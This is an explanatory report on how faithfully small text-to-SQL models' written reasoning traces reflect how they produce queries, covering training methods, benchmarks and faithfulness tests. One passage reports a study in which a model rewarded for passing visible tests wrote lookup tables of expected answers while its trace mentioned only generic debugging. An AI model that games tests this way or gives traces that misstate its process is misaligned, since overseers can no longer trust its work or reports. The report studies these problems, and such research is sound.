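# How far the written reasoning of small text-to-SQL models explains their queries

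## Small models that write SQL, and the reasoning they show

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query that answers it, given a description of the database. SQL (Structured Query Language) is the standard language for getting data out of relational databases, which store data in tables linked by shared columns. Many people who need a figure from such a database cannot write SQL, but language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, can write the query for them.

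Many of these models write out some reasoning before the query, such as which tables matter, how the tables connect, and which rows to keep. This text is the model's trace, or chain of thought. Producing the query without a trace is called direct generation. There is little direct evidence on whether a small model's trace can safely be taken as an account of how it produced the query. This matters because a trace reads like such an account, and someone deciding whether to trust the query will be tempted to treat it as one.

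### Why organisations use small models

"Small" here means up to about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger commercial models generally write better SQL, but they run on their owners' computers, so using one means sending out each question along with the database's schema (its tables, their columns and the links between them). Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, writes that many organisations cannot do this because of data residency (rules on where data may be kept), privacy and cost. A model that runs in-house avoids the problem, but only if the organisation controls the hardware.

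Small models are also attractive because they are fast. Sheng and Xu (2025), in *SLM-SQL*, worked with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters because they answer quickly and fit on modest devices. Writing a reasoning trace slows them down, since the model has to produce several sentences before the query. Solanki, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning*, list this delay as a limitation of their method but note that a small model's faster output offsets some of it.

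### A question, a schema and a query

Take a shop whose database has four tables:

- `customers`: `customer_id`, `name`, `city`
- `orders`: `order_id`, `customer_id`, `order_date`
- `order_items`: `order_id`, `product_id`, `quantity`
- `products`: `product_id`, `product_name`, `category`

A manager wants to know: "How many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025?" This query gives the answer:

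```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN order_items AS oi ON oi.order_id = o.order_id
JOIN products AS p ON p.product_id = oi.product_id
WHERE p.category = 'Grocery'
  AND o.order_date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND o.order_date < '2026-01-01';
```

The query is easiest to read from the second line. `FROM orders AS o` starts with the table of orders and gives it the short name `o`. The first `JOIN` attaches the items in each order, matching them by order number, and the second attaches the product details for each item. The result is a table with a row for every product in every order. `WHERE` keeps only the grocery rows from 2025. Finally, `COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)` in the top line counts the different customer numbers in the remaining rows.

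`DISTINCT` matters more than it might seem. Suppose four rows survive the filter:

| customer_id | order_date | product_name |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2025-03-02 | Rice |
| 17 | 2025-03-02 | Apples |
| 17 | 2025-08-19 | Rice |
| 42 | 2025-05-11 | Flour |

Two customers bought groceries. Without `DISTINCT`, the query would count rows and return 4. The query does not need the `customers` table because each order already includes its customer's number.

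A model that writes its reasoning first might produce the following trace (a constructed example, not a real model's output):

> The goal is to count customers, with each customer counted once. The `products` table holds the category, `orders` holds the customer and the date, and `order_items` connects them. The query joins `orders` to `order_items` on `order_id`, then `order_items` to `products` on `product_id`. It keeps rows where the category is 'Grocery' and the order date falls in 2025. It then counts the distinct values of `customer_id`.

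Real traces can look much like this. Solanki and colleagues took an existing 7-billion-parameter model and trained it further on worked examples of this kind, a process called fine-tuning. One example uses a shop database whose tables include customers, orders, order items and products. Its trace covers the choice of table first, then the columns, then whether the query needs a filter, a join, or any counting or sorting.

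### How researchers score the queries

Two public collections of questions dominate the field. One is *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which contains 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries on 200 databases from 138 subject areas. No database appears in both the training and test sets, so models are tested on schemas that were not in the training set.

*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 question-query pairs on 95 databases. The databases total 33.4 gigabytes and cover 37 professional fields. Their data are messy, with salaries stored as text containing "US$", for example. The questions can also require outside knowledge, such as the fact that a basketball database records the center position as `pos = C`.

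Each question comes with a reference query, which the benchmark treats as the right answer. The usual score is execution accuracy: the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the reference query. If $V_n$ is the result of the reference query for question $n$ and $\hat{V}_n$ the result of the model's query, then over $N$ questions

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n)$$

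where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two results are the same and 0 when they differ.

BIRD's official script counts two results as the same if they contain the same set of rows, ignoring order and repeats. Beskorovainyi first used a stricter comparison that counted repeats. Switching to the official comparison, run on clean copies of the databases, raised the scores by 3.6 to 5.5 points, which is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this field report. The score also depends only on the results, not the query, so a wrong query can earn a point if it happens to return the right result on the one database used for grading.

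The reference query can also be wrong. Beskorovainyi cites recent audits that found substantial annotation errors in BIRD, and some questions have more than one fair reading. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data* (2026) separates its system's disagreements with the reference queries into real mistakes and valid alternative readings. The manager's question could produce a valid alternative reading if a customer ordered rice on 31 December 2025 and paid for it in January, because "bought" could mean either ordered or paid for. In 2023 Li and colleagues measured GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at 54.89% on BIRD against 92.96% for people, but the title of the 2026 paper suggests that this comparison is out of date.

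Small models need special training to beat GPT-4's earlier score on the BIRD benchmark. In Beskorovainyi's tests, a 7-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning for the task scored 42.6% on the development questions, below GPT-4's 46.35%. Sheng and Xu reached 67.08% on the same questions by fine-tuning a model of only 1.5 billion parameters and generating many queries for each question. The model writes 64 candidates, a vote over their results selects one, and a second model is used when the vote is split. The trace attached to the winning query is written before the vote, so it contains no information about it.

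### Four questions in one

The question "Is the reasoning reliable?" contains at least four separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

One question is whether writing a reasoning trace makes a model's queries more accurate. Researchers test this by comparing execution accuracy with traces and under direct generation, over a whole benchmark. The result applies to a model or a training method, so it cannot be used to judge an individual trace. A gain in accuracy also would not show that a query came from the steps in its trace.

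Agreement means that, within a single output, the query does what the trace describes. Suppose the model writes the five steps above and then a query that begins `SELECT COUNT(o.customer_id)`. Step 5 is to count distinct customers, but the query counts rows, so the trace and query don't agree. They can agree even when both are wrong. If step 5 had been "count the matching rows", this query would agree with it, and the manager would still get 4 instead of 2.

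Neither of these shows whether the model used the steps. Testing that requires an intervention, such as changing "2025" to "2024" in step 4, leaving the manager's question unchanged, and letting the model go on to write the query. If the new query filters on 2024, it depends on step 4. If it still filters on 2025, the date came from somewhere else, most likely straight from the question. A query can therefore fail this test even if it agreed with the original trace in every detail. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point in a formal setting: when a model's chain of steps is consistent, observation alone cannot distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation added after the fact.

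Disclosure holds when the trace mentions the parts of the input that changed the answer. Suppose the prompt also includes a solved example from the finance department, where the year starts on 1 July. The model's trace now reads "2025 means 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026", and the query filters on those dates. Agreement holds, and so does dependence if editing the dates in the trace changes the dates in the query. But if we delete the finance example, the model goes back to the calendar year. Disclosure therefore fails, because the example changed the answer and the trace never mentions it. The manager reading the trace would see an odd definition of "2025" but would have no reason to look for the example that caused it.

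### Convincing and faithful

Researchers often use "faithfulness" to cover both dependence and disclosure, and it is easy to confuse with plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

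Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because someone who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. A panel of database experts who rate traces as clear and sensible has therefore measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

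A trace can faithfully explain a query that is wrong. If a model mistakenly leaves out `DISTINCT` because it decided in its trace to count rows, the trace is useful because it shows where the mistake came in.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the output of reasoning models tends to be more structured and persuasive, which makes false content in it harder to spot. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will ever be strictly faithful everywhere, and they call for measuring how faithful a method is on each task or type of input. For example, a SQL model's traces might be a good guide to how it chose which tables to join but a poor guide to how it chose its filters.

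### What kinds of evidence exist

Many studies measure the accuracy of small SQL models. *Think2SQL* (2025) fine-tuned models with and without reasoning text. Adding the reasoning raised the score of the 3-billion-parameter model from 42.7% to 46.0% and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 44.3% to 49.4%. *Knowledge Distillation with Structured Chain-of-Thought for Text-to-SQL* (2025) trained a small model on structured traces, and it reached 84% of the execution accuracy of its larger teacher model.

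In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning steps of their training data, each followed by a correction. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on this data scored 58.70% on BIRD's development questions, against 54.71% for the same model trained on clean steps. Because they edited the training data and not the model's own trace as it was answering, the experiment doesn't test whether the model's queries depend on its written reasoning. *TinySQL* (2025) examines the internals of SQL models of 33 million to 1 billion parameters to find the components that produce each part of a query. This gives evidence about how the models produce queries, but not about written traces.

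Most of the evidence on dependence and disclosure comes from tasks other than writing SQL. On dependence, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) edited steps in school mathematics problems and recorded whether the model ignored the change, corrected it or carried it through to the answer. On disclosure, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model that was rewarded in training for passing visible tests on programming tasks. With ordinary training, the model often wrote a lookup table of the expected answers, while its trace contained only generic remarks about debugging.

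Some of these results concern training methods commonly used for small SQL models. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2025), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report that fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness of traces on average across four datasets. *RFEval* (2026) suggests that rewarding correct final answers can produce accurate models with incoherent traces. Correct answers and sound traces do not always occur together. In the question-answering experiments of *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), only 2.5% of cases on one dataset and 22.61% on another had both. None of these results were measured on SQL, where a query has to fit a schema exactly, so the figures may not apply there.

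Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no study that edits the written reasoning of a small fine-tuned SQL model and checks whether the query changes. The closest study, *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve general-purpose models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. In one of its four tasks, the model writes a query over a table and then judges whether a statement about the table is true. The researchers change a column or an operator in the query and check whether the verdict changes to match. Writing the query raised average accuracy from 0.41 to 0.49, but the verdict fit the query both before and after the edit in only about 22% of cases. Much of the failure disappeared when an external tool ran the query, so the models had partly been struggling to work out the query's result unaided. The task also differs from text-to-SQL, where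 the query is the final answer rather than an intermediate step.

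## How a small model learns to write reasoning before its query

Benchmarks such as Spider and BIRD pair questions with queries but contain no written reasoning. Training must therefore either give a small model reasoning traces to imitate or reward it for traces it writes itself. These methods connect the trace to the query differently, and the connection is usually weaker than it appears from the finished text.

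### Imitating a teacher that works forwards

In distillation, a large "teacher" model writes reasoning traces and queries for many questions, and a smaller "student" model trains on that text. *ExCoT* (Zhai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher. The prompt included the schema, the question and three worked examples, but not the reference query. GPT-4o attempted each question up to 32 times. A program then ran the last block of SQL in each attempt and kept the attempt only if the result matched that of the reference query. This left about 5,600 examples from BIRD and 6,100 from Spider.

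The students in *ExCoT* have 32 and 70 billion parameters, but *Think2SQL* used the same approach for small models, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as teacher and only 1,142 traces. DeepSeek-R1 answered 684 of 800 simple questions correctly but only 265 of 500 medium ones. Filtering by execution therefore removes a larger share of the harder questions, and the student is trained only on reasoning for questions the teacher answered correctly.

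The filter also checks only the query. If a trace plans to count rows but the query counts distinct customers, the filter keeps the attempt as long as the result is right. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their traces may contain redundant steps and contradictions. Filtering can still remove some bad reasoning, because a teacher that relies on a mistaken step will often write a wrong query. The more the teacher's queries depend on its traces, the more bad reasoning the filter removes.

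The student learns to predict the surviving text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Let $q$ be the question, $d$ the schema, $r$ the trace and $s$ the query. The training loss for one example is the negative log-probability of the trace and query together:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(r,s \mid q,d) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log P(r_t \mid q,d,r_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|s|}\log P(s_t \mid q,d,r,s_{<t})$$

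The first sum covers the tokens of the trace and the second covers the tokens of the query. Every token has the same weight, so the longer text contributes more terms. Traces in *ExCoT* averaged 560 tokens after this stage of training. *OmniSQL* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that queries in BIRD average about 25 pieces when split at the spaces. Column names often break into several tokens, so if the average query comes to 50 tokens, the trace supplies 560 of the 610 terms, or 92%. Its share of the loss may be smaller, because stock phrases soon become easy to predict and add little. Even so, the student mostly practises the teacher's wording.

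No term in the loss compares the trace with the query. The student can use the trace in the second sum because $r$ is part of its input. If the trace has just included the condition that the category must be 'Grocery', the student can easily predict the next few tokens by copying it. But the manager's question also contains the word "grocery", and the schema lists the `category` column, so the student can reach the same loss by taking the filter from the question instead.

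### Traces written with the answer in view

A teacher model that works forwards to a query wastes many attempts. An alternative is to put the reference query in the prompt and ask for the steps that lead to it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with GPT-4o-mini to train ten models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They describe the resulting traces as reliable and accurate because the teacher already had the answer. This is a good reason to trust the query at the end of a trace, but the teacher never had to find that query, so there is little reason to treat the steps as a record of how anyone found it.

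The largest public collection of SQL traces comes from the same kind of process. For *OmniSQL*, Li and colleagues used language models to build 2.5 million examples. The models created a database from a web table, wrote a query for it, and then wrote a question that the query would answer. A model then received the schema, the question and the query, and wrote eight candidate traces, each ending in its own query. A program ran these queries, grouped the traces by result, and selected one from the largest group.

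Some traces do more than justify the query in the prompt. Li and colleagues found that a trace sometimes ended with a different query, which often fitted the question better, for example by dropping an unnecessary column or repairing a wrong join. In those cases the model that wrote the trace had done some reasoning of its own, but they do not report how often this happened.

Very small models have also been trained on these traces. Sheng and Xu trained theirs on 916,156 examples from the collection. They removed any text after the query, typically explanations or reflections, and put the text before it inside markers that label it as thinking. The "thinking" that users see is therefore modelled on explanations by a language model that had the query in its prompt.

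For the manager's question, a teacher with `COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)` in its prompt can write "one customer may place several orders, so count each customer once" without risk of overlooking the point. The student has to write that sentence before the query exists, and it may have learned the confident phrasing without learning how to tell when it applies.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer shapes a trace. They call this effect anchoring and measure it in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the trace, leaving out words already in the question. Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in the model's uncertainty about the next token when the answer is added to the prompt:

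$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\Big[H(\,\cdot \mid q, r_{<t}) - H(\,\cdot \mid q, a, r_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A large value means that the answer influenced the trace throughout, even if none of the answer's words appear in it. Probabilistic anchoring measures the reverse, how much the trace reveals about the answer. If the model's surprise at the answer averages 2 bits per token without the trace and 1 bit with it, the score is 0.5.

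They compared several ways of prompting a 4-billion-parameter model to write reasoning traces, using 5,000 general chatbot requests for each. The scores below are calibrated so that traces written without the answer mark the low end and the answer itself, pasted in as a trace, marks the high end.

| Instruction to the trace writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the route to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
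| Same, but do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Same, with stronger warnings | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the writer to hide the answer removed a few telltale words but made the writing depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear after being told not to. The measurements show the increase but do not establish that the same effect caused it.

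To reduce the answer's influence, they ask for an outline before the trace. Each step of the outline has a label such as "plan", "infer" or "backtrack" and a short description with no values in it, for example "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The writer then expands the outline into a full trace. The answer still influences the trace because it stays in the prompt, but less than before. With the outline, the share of traces that scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rose from 38.0% to 54.8%.

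The difference carried over to students. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before this training. Its score fell to 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-visible traces, to 40.0% with traces written from outlines, and to 44.2% when a specially trained teacher wrote the outlines. Anchoring cannot explain the whole fall, because the training questions contained little mathematics of that difficulty. In a separate test on open-ended requests, students scored 44.0 when trained on ordinary answer-visible traces, 46.7 with the best of three forward traces, and 48.2 with traces from outlines.

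None of this involved SQL, where the probabilistic score would be harder to interpret. A good SQL trace names the tables, joins and filters, so it should make the query easy to predict. A high score would be as consistent with a thorough trace as with one worked backward from the query. Trajectory anchoring would be more informative, because it compares the same trace with and without the query in the prompt.

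### A model trained to explain queries

In *Rationalization Models for Text-to-SQL*, Rossiello, Pham and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches. They call a trace a rationale if the model that wrote it did not have the answer, and a rationalization if it did. A 70-billion-parameter teacher, starting from two hand-annotated examples, wrote rationales that led to a correct result for 53.18% of BIRD's training questions. Adding its successful rationales to the pool of examples and trying again raised this to 73.86% after 13 rounds. For the remaining questions, the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model trained only to write the steps leading to a reference query included in its input. This raised coverage to 99.02%, so rationalizations account for about a quarter of the questions.

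Even the rationales were based in some part on the reference query. For each question, a program picked the worked examples whose SQL keywords best matched that query's. The teacher never received the query itself, but a prompt full of nested queries strongly suggests that the answer is nested too.

The format of these traces is more promising. After an opening plan, each step is a piece of SQL that runs, and the steps grow towards the final query. For the shop, two of the middle steps might be:

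```sql
-- Find the orders that contain a grocery product
SELECT oi.order_id
FROM order_items AS oi
JOIN products AS p ON p.product_id = oi.product_id
WHERE p.category = 'Grocery';

-- Add the customer who placed each order
SELECT o.customer_id
FROM orders AS o
JOIN order_items AS oi ON oi.order_id = o.order_id
JOIN products AS p ON p.product_id = oi.product_id
WHERE p.category = 'Grocery';
```

A reader can run each step and find where the numbers become wrong. The student's final query is also more likely to depend on this kind of trace than on loose prose, because the trace already contains most of the query for the student to copy. Rossiello and colleagues did not test for this dependence.

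Their quality check ran only the final query, so it can miss errors in the reasoning, as the example trace in their appendix shows. The question is how many students of the most popular professors have a research capability of 5. The plan lists `student` among the required tables, but the final query joins only the professors' table to the table of research assistants. The query doesn't need `student`, so the plan is wrong on that point but the result is unaffected. A model trained on such traces learns that a plan may list tables the query doesn't use.

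### Preferring right attempts to wrong ones

Imitation uses only successful attempts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also makes use of failures. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned each of their models on the GPT-4o-mini traces, then had the model make several attempts at each training question. They labelled an attempt correct if its query returned the same result as the reference query, and paired a correct attempt $c^+$ with an incorrect one $c^-$ at random. Each $c$ is a whole output, trace and query together. The loss is

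$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(c^+ \mid q,d)}{\pi_0(c^+ \mid q,d)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(c^- \mid q,d)}{\pi_0(c^- \mid q,d)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds $\pi$ near $\pi_0$. Training widens the gap between the correct attempt and the incorrect one.

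How this training affects the trace depends on the pair. If the two attempts share the same trace and differ only in the query, the trace's probabilities cancel in the subtraction and the loss acts on the query alone. With random pairs the traces usually differ, and the loss then favours the correct attempt's entire trace over the other, including any mistaken steps. The labels can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that some wrong queries return the right result because Spider's data is simple.

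DPO nevertheless worked better with traces. It lowered accuracy on BIRD for six of the ten models when they trained without traces, but raised it for all ten, by 0.8 to 4.5 points, when they trained with them. An analysis of one 7-billion-parameter model suggests why. When that model trained on bare queries, the share of its queries that failed to run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%, even as its implicit reward score kept rising. When it trained on traces, the share fell from 7.6% to 5.1%.

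Preference training with traces also corrected 12 of 30 errors involving missing values or `DISTINCT`, against 3 of 31 without traces. The gains persisted when a much weaker model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote the traces instead of GPT-4o-mini. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the step-by-step style is itself useful. That leaves open how much the individual steps matter, and whether the model fixed errors with duplicates by reasoning about them in writing and acting on what it wrote.

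### Rewarding the result

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces, so it doesn't need a teacher's, and a program scores each attempt. *Think2SQL* bases 85% of the reward on the query's result, 10% on putting the trace and the query inside the right markers, and 5% on using each marker exactly once. The model must therefore produce something in the form of a trace, but no part of the reward depends on the trace's content.

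The training method is Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward $R_i$ minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{sd}(R)}$$

Suppose the model makes six attempts at the manager's question (*Think2SQL* used 16), and two of them return the right number. If a right result earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 1/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. The right attempts get an advantage of (1 − 1/3)/0.47, or about +1.41, and the wrong ones get about −0.71. The marker rewards make no difference when all six attempts use the markers properly, since adding the same amount to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. The six attempts might look like this:

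| Attempt | Last step of the trace | Query | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count distinct customers | Counts distinct customers | 1 | +1.41 |
| 2 | Count the matching rows | Counts distinct customers | 1 | +1.41 |
| 3 | Count distinct customers | Filters on the wrong year | 0 | −0.71 |
| 4 | Count the matching rows | Counts rows | 0 | −0.71 |
| 5 | Count the orders | Counts orders | 0 | −0.71 |
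| 6 | Count distinct customers | Misspells a column and fails | 0 | −0.71 |

GRPO then gives every token in an attempt that attempt's advantage. Leaving out the terms that keep each update small, the model's parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts, $T_i$ is the length of attempt $i$ in tokens, $x$ is the prompt, and each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change that would make one token more likely. The symbol $A_i$ has no $t$ in it, so the formula cannot treat a good step differently from a bad one in the same attempt. In attempt 2, the mistaken step "count the matching rows" becomes more likely, along with the correct query that contradicts it. In attempts 3 and 6, the sound step becomes less likely because of an error elsewhere.

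One might expect these accidents to average out over thousands of attempts, because sound traces should lead to correct queries more often than mistaken ones do, and so earn more reward. Suppose half the attempts at a question have a sound trace and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half have a mistaken trace and succeed 20% of the time. The overall success rate is 40%, and in a large group the average advantage is about +0.41 for sound traces and −0.41 for mistaken ones. Training would then favour sound traces, even though it also rewards some mistaken ones.

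This reply holds only if the quality of the trace affects the query. If the model derives its query directly from the question and schema, sound and unsound traces might both succeed 40% of the time. Their average advantages would then both be zero, and training would not favour the sound ones. Rewarding results can therefore improve a trace where the query already depends on it, but it can't be relied on to create that dependence. It also doesn't discourage mistakes that leave the result unchanged, such as a plan that lists a table the query never uses.

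Reinforcement learning may also affect the length of traces. *Think2SQL* prints a trace from a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, which is about a quarter as long as one from a model that first imitated DeepSeek-R1's traces. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning discouraging tokens that do not affect the reward, while a model that learned to write at length by imitation continues to do so. Two traces are weak evidence for this, particularly as they answer different questions. In *ExCoT*, by contrast, preference training lengthened the average trace from 560 tokens to 910.

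The shorter of the two *Think2SQL* traces is the sounder one. It sets out a three-step plan for finding the patient with the lowest body mass index, and its query broadly follows that plan. The longer trace is for a question about which products have changed price more than three times. It includes doubts, the idea of counting entries in the price history, and several trial queries, but the final query finds products that have ever cost more than 3.

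## Whether writing the reasoning improves the query, and whether its content is the cause

Small models usually write more accurate SQL after training on reasoning traces, though the gain ranges from nothing to about ten points depending on the model, the questions and the style of trace. Even a large gain doesn't show that the content of the traces helps, because more training, more text before the query, or a more familiar output format could also raise the score.

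### How large the gain is

Solanki and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, on questions and queries, and another on questions, reasoning traces and queries. They tested both versions and the original model on 600 Spider questions, of which 10% were easy, 50% medium and 40% hard.

| Training | Execution accuracy | Correct answers out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
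| None | 36.17% | 217 |
| Queries only | 45.33% | 272 |
| Traces and queries | 54.50% | 327 |

Adding traces gained 55 questions (9.17 points), as many as training on queries alone had gained. But the version with traces also went through its training data five times rather than three, and it had a larger adapter, with a setting of 32 rather than 16. The adapter is the small set of extra parameters that this kind of fine-tuning adjusts while the original model stays fixed, and a larger one gives training more room to change the model's behaviour. Solanki and colleagues did not train a queries-only version with these larger settings, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with traces.

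Much of the improvement over the untrained model came from writing SQL that runs. The untrained model produced 223 queries that failed to execute, and the version trained on traces produced 106. Subtracting these from the wrong answers leaves 160 queries from the untrained model and 167 from the trained one that ran but returned the wrong result. Some of the 167 probably replaced queries that had failed to execute. Still, training on traces did not reduce the total number of mistakes like leaving `DISTINCT` out of the manager's query. Solanki and colleagues do not report the number of failed queries for the queries-only version, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the traces.

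*Knowledge Distillation with Structured Chain-of-Thought for Text-to-SQL* compares two styles of trace. The teacher was GPT-4o, and the student was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. One version of the student learned from free-form traces, and another, called Struct-SQL, learned from query plans, which list the operations a database engine would carry out. For the manager's question, the plan would be to open `products`, scan it for grocery rows, look up the matching rows in `order_items` and `orders`, and output the count.

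The researchers tested every version on BIRD's mini-dev set of 500 questions:

| Training | Prompt asks for | Overall | Simple | Moderate | Challenging | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plan | 17.0% | 34.5% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 1,465 |
| Queries only | Plan | 34.3% | 45.9% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 198 |
| Free-form traces | Free-form trace | 36.9% | 49.3% | 33.2% | 27.5% | 99 |
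| Free-form traces | Plan | 29.2% | 46.6% | 24.8% | 14.7% | 145 |
| Plans | Plan | 45.0% | 65.5% | 40.4% | 25.5% | 362 |

Training on free-form traces beat training on queries alone by only 2.6 points, or about 13 questions. The queries-only model had the advantage of more than 9,000 training examples, against 1,000 for the free-form model. But it was trained with a plain instruction to write SQL and tested with a prompt asking for a plan, and such a mismatch can lower the score. In the fourth row, the model trained on free-form traces lost 7.7 points when the prompt asked for a plan, even though the prompt included worked examples of plans.

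The queries-only version probably suffered in the same way. Its published error rates imply that about 9% of its attempts contained no SQL, compared with 2.2% for the version with free-form traces. That difference is larger than the 2.6-point gap between their scores, so its score of 34.3% may well understate what direct generation can do.

The training queries differed too. The versions with traces learned from GPT-4o's queries, which a program had checked by running them, while the queries-only version learned from BIRD's reference queries, some of which are wrong. The comparison has no student trained on GPT-4o's queries without the traces, so it can't separate these effects.

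The comparison between plans and free-form traces is cleaner, because both versions had the same teacher, number of examples and selection procedure. The version with plans scored 8.1 points higher. It also scored higher on Mistral-7B, a different base model, by 29.3% to 25.1%. But the plans were more than three times as long, so this comparison does not separate the effect of their structure from that of their length.

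Struct-SQL's errors suggest that plans help the model write queries that run and queries that group rows. The share of queries that could not run fell from 21.2% with free-form traces to 16.8% with plans, mostly because the model referred to fewer columns that don't exist. Training on queries alone had reduced that share only from 24.6% to 23.6%. With plans, accuracy on queries that group rows rose from 34.3% to 42.0%.

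Joins were the exception, where free-form traces did better and Struct-SQL scored 25.5% against GPT-4o's 36.4%. This is surprising if the student works from its plan, since a plan specifies how to join the tables.

### Where the gain appears

Su, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-SQL Revisited*, tested whether traces matter most on hard questions, where a model has more to work out. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, each with and without a five-stage trace, kept the rest of the procedure the same, and evaluated them on all 2,147 questions in Spider's test set.

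| Model and training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, queries only | 96.62% | 76.20% | 70.19% | 71.58% | 77.04% |
| Qwen3-8B, traces | 94.95% | 80.32% | 81.09% | 79.25% | 82.24% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, queries only | 96.28% | 75.30% | 69.49% | 67.76% | 76.01% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, traces | 96.62% | 74.93% | 68.25% | 73.22% | 76.01% |

Qwen3-8B fits the expectation, with a gain of 10.9 points on hard questions and a small loss on easy ones. LLaMA3.1-8B gained nothing overall, though Su and colleagues argue that traces shifted its accuracy towards the most difficult questions. But its gain of 5.5 points on extra hard questions amounts to only ten questions out of about 183, and its accuracy fell on hard ones. The difference between the two models is much clearer than any shift within LLaMA3.1-8B. Su and colleagues suggest that traces help only if the base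 model can already break a problem into parts, but they did not test this.

Struct-SQL shows the opposite pattern, with plans adding 19.6 points over queries alone on BIRD's simple questions and only 4.9 on the challenging ones. The two benchmarks grade difficulty differently, and BIRD's databases are messier, so a 4-billion-parameter model that tends to invent column names can fail even on simple questions. Traces may help wherever they address a model's weakness, whether or not the question is hard.

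If traces help on some questions and not others, a model could learn when to write one. Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*. It has 30 billion parameters, too many to count as small in this report, but it uses only 3 billion of them for each token.

For the training data, the model attempted each BIRD training question 16 times directly, without a trace, and 16 times with one. If all 16 direct attempts were right, the training example had no trace. If any direct attempt failed and at least one attempt with a trace succeeded, the example included a trace. This rule favours traces, since a question gets one even if 15 direct attempts succeeded and only one attempt with a trace did.

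| Training | Spider, one query | Spider, vote of eight | BIRD, one query | BIRD, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never write a trace | 83.81% | 84.20% | 56.91% | 57.79% |
| Always write a trace | 84.59% | 87.07% | 56.88% | 59.80% |
| Choose | 85.26% | 86.68% | 57.15% | 60.23% |

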